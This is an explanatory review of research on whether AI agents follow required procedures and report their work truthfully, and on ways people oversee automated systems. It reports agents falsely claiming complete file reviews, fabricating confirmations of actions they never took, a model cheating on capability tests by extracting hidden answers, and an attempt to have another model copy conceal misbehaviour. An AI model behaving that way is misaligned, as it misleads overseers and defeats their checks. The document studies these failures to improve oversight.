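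Shin also had six language models judge the same text. They were right 40 to 53 per cent of the time on average, and the best reached 60 per cent. Shin compares this with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three categories. But a judge that labelled everything "genuine" would have been right on 15 of 29, or 52 per cent, which is about as good as the better averages. These results are preliminary, but together with the raters' results they suggest that the reports in this sample contained little information about which category they belonged to. Programs that scored the logs were right at least 95 per cent of the time.

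### Earlier tests of whether agents follow procedures

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents followed the prescribed method on 663 tasks for a bank, a motor vehicle department, a healthcare provider, a library and an online market. Before booking a driving test, for instance, the agent must verify that the customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. More than a year later, Shin counted about 75 earlier benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and held that none measured whether an AI system had followed the prescribed method, which is wrong as a general claim.

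An agent could make the right decision by guessing, so Li and colleagues also wrote a program that compares the agent's recorded actions with a map of the checks that each action requires. The agent passes only if it breaks no rule, leaves the database in the right state and makes the required checks first. GPT-4o passed 69 per cent of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B 31 per cent. o1, a model built for longer reasoning, passed 92 per cent of the healthcare tasks. An agent can fail by making a wrong decision as well as by skipping a check, so these pass rates don't measure only whether it followed the procedure.

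Other papers followed before Shin's preprint appeared in May 2026. *SOP-Bench* (2025) tests agents on industrial standard operating procedures. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) defines "corrupt success" as a run in which an agent reaches the correct end state but violates mandatory constraints. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), an airline agent earned full marks on an established benchmark even though it had skipped verifying that its changes had gone through.

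A narrower version of Shin's claim may still hold. The procedures in *AgentOrca* are the operator's rules, whereas Shin's auditor chooses a method for one job. Shin also compares the log with the agent's own account of what it did, which Li and colleagues did not set out to do.

### Right results by the wrong route

More recent work confirms that agents often get the right result without taking the required steps. *PolicyGuide* (2026) measures how often a telecoms support agent both solves the customer's problem and does everything the manual requires, such as identifying the customer, diagnosing the fault before changing anything and getting consent. A standard agent did both in 17.5 per cent of 160 runs. With software guiding it through the whole workflow, the rate was 56.2 per cent. In an insurance task in *CXBench* (2026), a model submitted a claim review with every field correct but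 skipped the required step of looking up the existing claim first.

*VISTA* (2026) also provides some independent support for Shin's idea that compliance is selective. It had coding agents build web applications from a visual design. The agents followed instructions about which software to build with, but often skipped those about checking the result. They never opened the design screenshot in 44.5 per cent of runs, and in 73 per cent they left out the required comparison of each page with the design. Results varied considerably between tools, however. Agents in OpenAI's Codex ignored the screenshot in 71.1 per cent of runs, compared with 21.8 per cent for those in Claude Code and Cursor.

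Some departures from a prescribed procedure matter much more than others. *AgentLens* (2026) collects 32 reviews of how coding agents followed a prescribed workflow. At least 15 found skipped or merged steps, or work that began before the user had approved it. At least 14 found formatting faults, such as a missing "STARTING STEP" heading, which an auditor could tolerate. A single compliance score that combines both kinds of fault is hard to interpret.

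Sometimes the procedure is at fault. *One Step at a Time* (2026) describes a warehouse test in which an agent had to validate barcodes with a tool. Agents that used the tool as instructed scored 45 per cent, while agents that skipped it and read the answer from the input data scored 57 per cent. The tool's result depended on whether the order number was even, so it disagreed with the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. An agent that followed the procedure perfectly could have scored at most 58.7 per cent. The shortcut hid this fault from anyone who looked only at the score.

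### Current agents and files they never opened

*The Compliance Gap* has a single author, Shin, and uses older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which have had several successors. No independent replication appears to have been published. The closest is a study with newer models that cites Shin's work but asks a somewhat different question.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit or a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were small enough for every model to take in at once. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review and put no pressure on them to hide anything. The researchers then used the log to find which files had reached the agent.

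Their standard was much more lenient than Shin's. Agents could read files in batches or hand them to other agents, and a file counted as "touched" if a single line found nowhere else had come up in any of their searches. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete reviews, 52.8 per cent explicitly claimed to be complete and another 27.5 per cent failed to mention the gap. Here are the results for four of the models and for all twelve together, as percentages of runs:

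| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

As in Shin, the agents' reports are a poor guide to what they did, but the gap here is smaller than Shin's extreme figures. Even if every agent that touched all the files said so, the compliance gap over all the runs would be 36 points, the share of false claims, compared with the 90 or 100 that Shin found under the default framing. Shin's measure gives an agent a smaller gap for saying nothing than for making a false claim, so Grok-4.6's gap would be at most 8 points even though more than half of its reports did not mention missing files.

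Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. This is only a correlation, and harder jobs might lead to both unread files and missed defects. Still, an auditor who relied on "I reviewed all the files" would have had less protection against missed defects than she thought.

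A language model, which was also given the list of untouched files, sorted the reports into these categories. Some of its classifications may be wrong, but the figures for files touched come only from the logs.

AI systems also make false reports outside file reviews. The agents tested in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sometimes claimed to have sent a message or redacted a document when the log contained no such action. One agent clicked a payment button, reported a confirmation that had never appeared, and then created calendar entries for a booking whose details it had not seen.

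Part of the cause may be that nobody tells the agent what to do when something goes wrong. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied cases in which a tool failed and the agent had to either report the failure or make up a value. Depending on the prompt, agents made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases. Adding one sentence that gave them a way to report the failure cut this rate about tenfold. When the tool's response clearly stated that it had failed, the agents reported the failure honestly. Shin's single correction had a similarly large effect. Both studies suggest that much of this behaviour is easy to change, at least where somebody has anticipated it.

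### Eleven hours or 270

A model's ability is also harder to measure when the model breaks the rules of a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR reported finding more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software (METR, 2026).

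By cheating, METR means that a model exploits bugs in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
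|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of what Sol can do. METR's tasks are not reliable for measuring such long horizons, and The Decoder noted that only five of the 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier scored at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks either below it or far above it, depending on how one counts the cheating.

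As in Shin's case, anyone who looked only at whether Sol had passed would have been badly misled. But Sol's case is weaker evidence of high ability without integrity. An agent that reads fifty files properly after a correction could have done so all along, but when Sol copies a hidden answer, we don't know whether it could have solved the task honestly. That is why the first and last rows of the table are so far apart. METR judged from other evidence that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, so the 270-hour figure probably reflects rule-breaking more than skill.

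METR also did not measure whether Sol's reports of its work were true, although incidents that OpenAI shared with it included an attempt to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. And it cautions that the wording of the prompts and the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, much as the framings did in Shin's experiment. (OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

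*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tests agents that audit medical records. It gives an agent credit for a method described in its report only where the log shows that the agent followed it, and otherwise grades what the agent actually did. It also marks an agent down for reaching a correct verdict through unsupported shortcuts, such as treating the time when a doctor ordered a procedure as the time when someone performed it.

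## Which forms of human oversight does the evidence support?

When an organisation can't rely on an AI system's account of its own work, it usually assigns a person to check that work. The experiments on complacency give little reason to think this is enough by itself. But researchers have tested ways of helping that person, and several reduce some kinds of error.

### Taking the task back for ten minutes

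*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether people monitor automation better after briefly doing its job. Participants flew a simulator for three half-hour sessions, tracking a target and managing fuel while an automated routine monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group monitored the engines by hand for 10 minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly did so. A control group left the engines to the routine throughout.

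Every group caught few of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. Detection improved significantly under both arrangements after the manual turn, so an employer might get most of the benefit by giving turns only to people who need them. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, too soon to show whether a hospital should schedule manual turns every hour or every month.

A manual turn could backfire if people do the task badly when they get it back. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in 1992 with 24 young adults who switched between manual and automated control every 10 minutes. They found no significant drop in performance when people returned to manual control, but with six people in each group, they could easily have missed a small drop. People also lose the automation's help during a manual turn. In the same study, automating one task improved performance on some of the others,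 although this benefit shrank with practice.

A pharmacist who handles 300 orders in an eight-hour day receives about six in 10 minutes. Checking them by hand takes 12 minutes, so the delay is small. The bigger danger is that nothing would catch her mistakes while she works by hand. The hospital could let the aid run in the background and show its verdicts after she has recorded hers, but neither experiment tested that.

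Regular manual work also doesn't guarantee that people keep their skills. The Polish endoscopists still did many examinations without AI. If AI caused the fall in their detection rate, those examinations did not prevent it.

### Practising with failures

Warning people that a system can fail is less effective than letting them experience a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and analysed the results of 23. A decision aid raised an alarm when something broke and then diagnosed the fault. All the students were told that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults in training.

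The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled most of the 14 faults correctly, but raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| Error | Students who had only heard a warning | Students who had also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Did not notice the second fault without an alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
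| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups were small, so the 80 and 18.2 per cent probably represent 8 students out of 10 and 2 out of 11. A difference that large is still unlikely to be due to chance. It had almost disappeared by the second silent fault, presumably because the other students had learned the same lesson from the first. Practice failures are therefore most valuable where an organisation can't risk letting its staff learn from the first real failure.

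Training in which the aid missed alarms did not protect students against a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, practice with wrong diagnoses made people verify diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them check more while the aid was silent. The pharmacist would therefore need practice both with dangerous doses that the aid misses and with wrong warnings.

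Practice that only gets people to check more may not be enough. On the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, students who later rejected its wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 per cent for those who accepted it. But a fifth of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to disprove it.

The students took the test on the same day as the training, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study improved after seeing their earlier results, even allowing for differences between tasks, but they may have just got used to the work. Since the effect of a single visible failure seemed to fade quickly, a hospital that trains its staff this way should probably repeat the exercise.

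### A second checker, and someone to answer to

Skitka found no significant improvement with a second crew member. On average, Skitka's crews missed about 31 per cent of the events the aid didn't announce. If two people each missed that share and checked independently, both should miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. But the two crew members were watching the same screen, and each could leave the checking to the other. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes in groups of three as they did alone.

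The co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, so the experiment is good evidence against adding a busy colleague who looks at the same display. It didn't test separate checks. A second pharmacist who works out the dose without seeing the aid's output or the first pharmacist's answer should be less likely to make the same errors. This roughly doubles the labour, so a hospital might reserve it for drugs like methotrexate.

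Accountability is much easier to impose, but the evidence for it is inconsistent. It made no significant difference to the professional pilots, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The pilots may have felt accountable already, which would leave less room for an instruction to help. Accountability can only make the pharmacist try harder, and it doesn't help her discover that the aid never opened the allergy record.

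### Explanations and confidence scores

Designers of AI systems have more often tried to give people better information. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted others' incomes with the help of an AI model. Showing them the model's confidence in each prediction helped them judge when to trust it, but didn't by itself make their decisions more accurate. To correct the model, a person needs information about the case that the model doesn't have.

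Explanations had even less effect in that study, and they can do harm. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) offers a way to reconcile such results with more hopeful ones, arguing that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In its five studies, 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when using them to verify the AI's answer took less effort than solving the maze.

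By that reasoning, the aid should show the pharmacist "dose too high for last Tuesday's kidney result". She can check the date in seconds and see that a newer result exists. Three paragraphs on how the drug leaves the body might impress her more, but checking them could take longer than working out the dose herself.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulation by AI systems, supports this conclusion. It reviews the evidence and concludes that giving people more information about a doubtful recommendation does not reliably reduce over-reliance. In one experiment it describes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and fewest when they saw the whole solution, which may be easier to check. The CORA trial is a reason for caution about citations, because most of the dermatologists who thought a source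 supported CORA's wrong answer gave up their own correct answer.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is still hard to calculate reliably how uncertain a language model's answer is, harder than for older models that make a single prediction. A confidence score that is high for wrong answers would encourage the reliance it was meant to prevent.

Another approach is to display the facts that the system uses. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. An automated aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After a period of perfect advice, it suggested a manoeuvre that would have put one aircraft in the path of another. Half of the participants also had a side view showing the aircraft's altitudes, which the usual radar display doesn't give. People with the side view did slightly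 better on routine conflicts and much better when the aid first failed.

The side view helped people understand the traffic, whether or not they understood the aid. But showing people the relevant facts is not always enough. Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed most of the wrong directives. The conflict between the advice and the facts probably also has to be easy to see.

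An organisation can also automate less of the job. In another experiment that Wickens describes, people controlled a simulated robotic arm. Some steered it themselves, guided by a line on the screen, and others used an autopilot that followed the line. The autopilot helped more when the line was right, but when the line led into a table, people using the autopilot did worse than those who were steering. An aid that marks unusual doses and leaves the decision to the pharmacist might be safer than one that approves doses itself, though it would help less when it was right.

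### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function makes people think before they can accept a system's advice, for example by having them wait for it or answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. Each question showed a meal, and participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. The simulated AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

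When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing function chose the ingredient it named 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for people who saw its advice and an explanation straight away. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient. The last row is an estimate from the published averages.

| Questions | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
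| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

People with a forcing function gained 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, but lost about 5 on the other three-quarters. Over 100 questions, that is nearly 5 more right answers where the AI was wrong and nearly 4 fewer where it was right, so their total hardly changed. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing functions reduce reliance on correct advice. A forcing function is therefore most useful where following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice. Even with a forcing function, people did far worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI at all.

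It is less clear how much forcing functions burden users. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the most effective designs in the 2021 study as often frustrating or cumbersome. Participants in the 2021 study rated the system as more complex with a forcing function (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they found the task no harder and didn't like the system significantly less. However, they answered only 26 questions in about 15 minutes, and a pharmacist who has to wait for the aid several hundred times a day may feel differently.

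Forcing functions also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of completely correct answers rose from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy demanding thought. Among the rest it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

Later evidence suggests this is not a general remedy. *AI Watchdog* describes a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The dermatologists in the CORA trial had to answer before they saw the AI's answer, and they still gave up 35 per cent of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The trial had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so answering first may have helped somewhat without solving the problem.

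A coding agent writes code that the user hasn't written, so the user may have no answer of their own to commit to. They could instead write down what might go wrong before they read the agent's work. *AI Watchdog* cites related research in which people were better able to verify an AI's data analysis when the system divided it into steps and assumptions that they could edit.

### Reports, reasoning and logs

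All these measures help people judge a result. If the auditor also needs to know whether an agent opened all fifty files, she needs evidence of what the agent did, which commonly comes in three kinds.

| Evidence | Who or what produces it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | The agent, usually after the work | Any step it skipped, and any claim it made up |
| Its written reasoning | The agent, during the work | Influences on its behaviour that it did not write down |
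| The tool-call log | The surrounding software, at each action | Whether the agent considered what it opened, and any action the software doesn't record |

The agent's report takes the least effort to read, but Shin and Smyth found that it is a poor guide to what the agent did. It is still useful because it contains the claims that somebody has to check.

Written reasoning is the text that many models produce as they work through a problem. It can show what a list of actions can't, such as a plan to skip the last twenty files because the first thirty looked alike. But the model produces this text too, and it can be incomplete or give reasons that did not cause the behaviour. It may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is less monitorable, meaning that someone who reads it is less likely to detect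 misbehaviour. An organisation that relies on reading a model's reasoning should therefore retest this method whenever it changes models.

The log is by far the best of the three for checking whether the agent opened a file, because the agent doesn't write it. This holds only if the agent also has no permission to edit it. The log can't show whether the agent considered the contents, so the auditor also needs a test like the dummy patient's record, such as an error planted in one of the files.

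In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) makes a similar case from computer security, where attackers have long exploited gaps such as a log that records events without their context. He argues that people will never fully understand agentic systems, so they should state their assumptions, link each claim to evidence they can inspect, and revisit both when the system changes. The paper doesn't test this approach, but the grounding of the Royal Majesty shows that an unchecked assumption can lead to an accident.

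### How many sessions to read

Reading every log takes too long when an organisation has thousands of sessions, so reviewers usually read a sample. Suppose an agent departs from its procedure in a proportion q of its sessions. The chance that a randomly chosen session contains no deviation is 1 − q. The chance that k such sessions all contain none is (1 − q)^k, so the chance that at least one of them contains a deviation is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

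If 5 per cent of sessions contain a deviation, a reviewer who reads 59 of them has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 1 per cent do, she has to read 299 for the same chance. At 10 minutes each, that is about 10 hours of reading in the first case and 50 in the second.

| Sessions with a deviation | Sessions to read if she recognises every deviation | Sessions to read if she recognises half |
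|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

These numbers depend on several assumptions:

- The reviewer picks sessions at random from the whole period. If the agent only skips the allergy record when the database link is down, a sample from one good week will contain no deviations.
- The agent doesn't behave differently in the sessions she picks.
- The log records the deviation.
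- There are many more sessions than she reads. If there are only 1,000 and 10 contain a deviation, 258 are enough.
- She recognises every deviation she sees.

The last assumption is the least realistic, given how many silent defects the programmers missed. A manager can measure a reviewer's recognition rate by adding sessions with known deviations to her sample. This would also give her practice with failures, which helped Bahner's students.

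Even if she recognises every deviation, 59 clean sessions only make a deviation rate of 5 per cent or more unlikely. The agent may still depart from the procedure less often than that. Sampling also misses most deviations. If 100 sessions in 10,000 contain one, a sample of 299 will include about 3 of them. That may be enough to decide whether to keep using the agent, but it doesn't protect the patients in the other 97 sessions.

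Where each deviation could injure someone, the hospital needs a program, like the ones Shin used, to compare every log with the list of required checks. Human reviewers could then spend their time on questions the program can't settle, such as whether an agent had a good reason to depart from the procedure.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. Under Article 14, companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the circumstances, the overseers must be able to:

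- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

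The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, which the National Law Review reported as entering into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as machinery.

The experiments test the item on automation bias more directly than the others. Skitka's results with training give a company that meets this requirement with a paragraph in the manual some reason to expect fewer commission errors, at least for a short time, but no reason to expect fewer omissions. A requirement to display the underlying data or to give overseers practice with failures would have better support.

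For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two officers have a better chance of catching a false match if they compare the photographs without knowing each other's verdict than if they look at one screen together, which would put them in much the same position as Skitka's crews.

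### Can an oversight rule do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He argues that the policies can make matters worse because they still reassure the public. An agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, then blame that official when the algorithm does harm.

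Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should be able to review both before the agency goes ahead.

One reply is that unreliable overseers can still be worth having. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts the evidence that people often oversee AI badly. He argues for institutions designed around distrust of the overseers too, with requirements such as justification, limited terms of office and collective decisions. This is convincing in principle, but someone would still have to test whether a particular institution catches more errors.

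Another reply is that Green's evidence comes largely from people who were given little help. Practice with missed alarms helped Bahner's students, so poor oversight isn't inevitable. But this result supports Green's proposal as much as it answers his criticism, because an agency would need similar results to show that its own arrangement worked.

Defenders of oversight rules could also argue that without them, agencies would use the same algorithms with nobody in charge. A person can hear an appeal or notice that a system built for adults is screening children, and experiments that count errors on standard cases don't measure these abilities. On standard cases, though, neither Skitka's students nor the dermatologists did much better than they would have by always following the system's advice. An agency that expects its reviewers to do better on such cases should have to provide evidence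 that they do.

Green's claim that oversight rules help agencies win acceptance for bad systems is about politics, so experiments on checking can't test it. It is most plausible where the rule only requires a person to be present. It would be less plausible for a hospital that put 100 known errors through its pharmacists' normal queue, stopped any they missed from reaching patients, and published how many they caught. If the pharmacists caught 30, the hospital could no longer present a pharmacist's signature as a reliable safeguard.

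### What an overseer needs

Overseers need time. In the programming study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Fixing the defect may account for part of the difference. But people who resolved it also spent 62 per cent of their time not typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who didn't, which fits the idea that they were reading and thinking. An employer who measured effort by keystrokes could miss this work.

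The overseer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the system she is checking. The pharmacist needs the latest blood test and the database's own record of which charts the aid opened, and the auditor needs the log and the files.

The evidence is of little use to people who lack the skill to interpret it. One participant accepted the code after running the tests, but told Dissanayake and colleagues, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation". In that study, programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents apparently didn't. An organisation that replaces its experienced programmers with people who are good at prompting may therefore lose the people who could find faults in the code.

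Finally, the pharmacist needs the authority to stop the system, and the organisation has to make clear that the decision is hers. Dykstra points out that a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and held responsible, whereas an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has assigned responsibility to someone. If the pharmacist discovers that the aid is displaying allergy checks it hasn't made, she should be able to switch it off without first persuading a manager who has to meet a target for orders per hour. The hospital also needs enough pharmacists to screen orders by hand while the aid is off. Otherwise, switching it off will make patients wait for their drugs.
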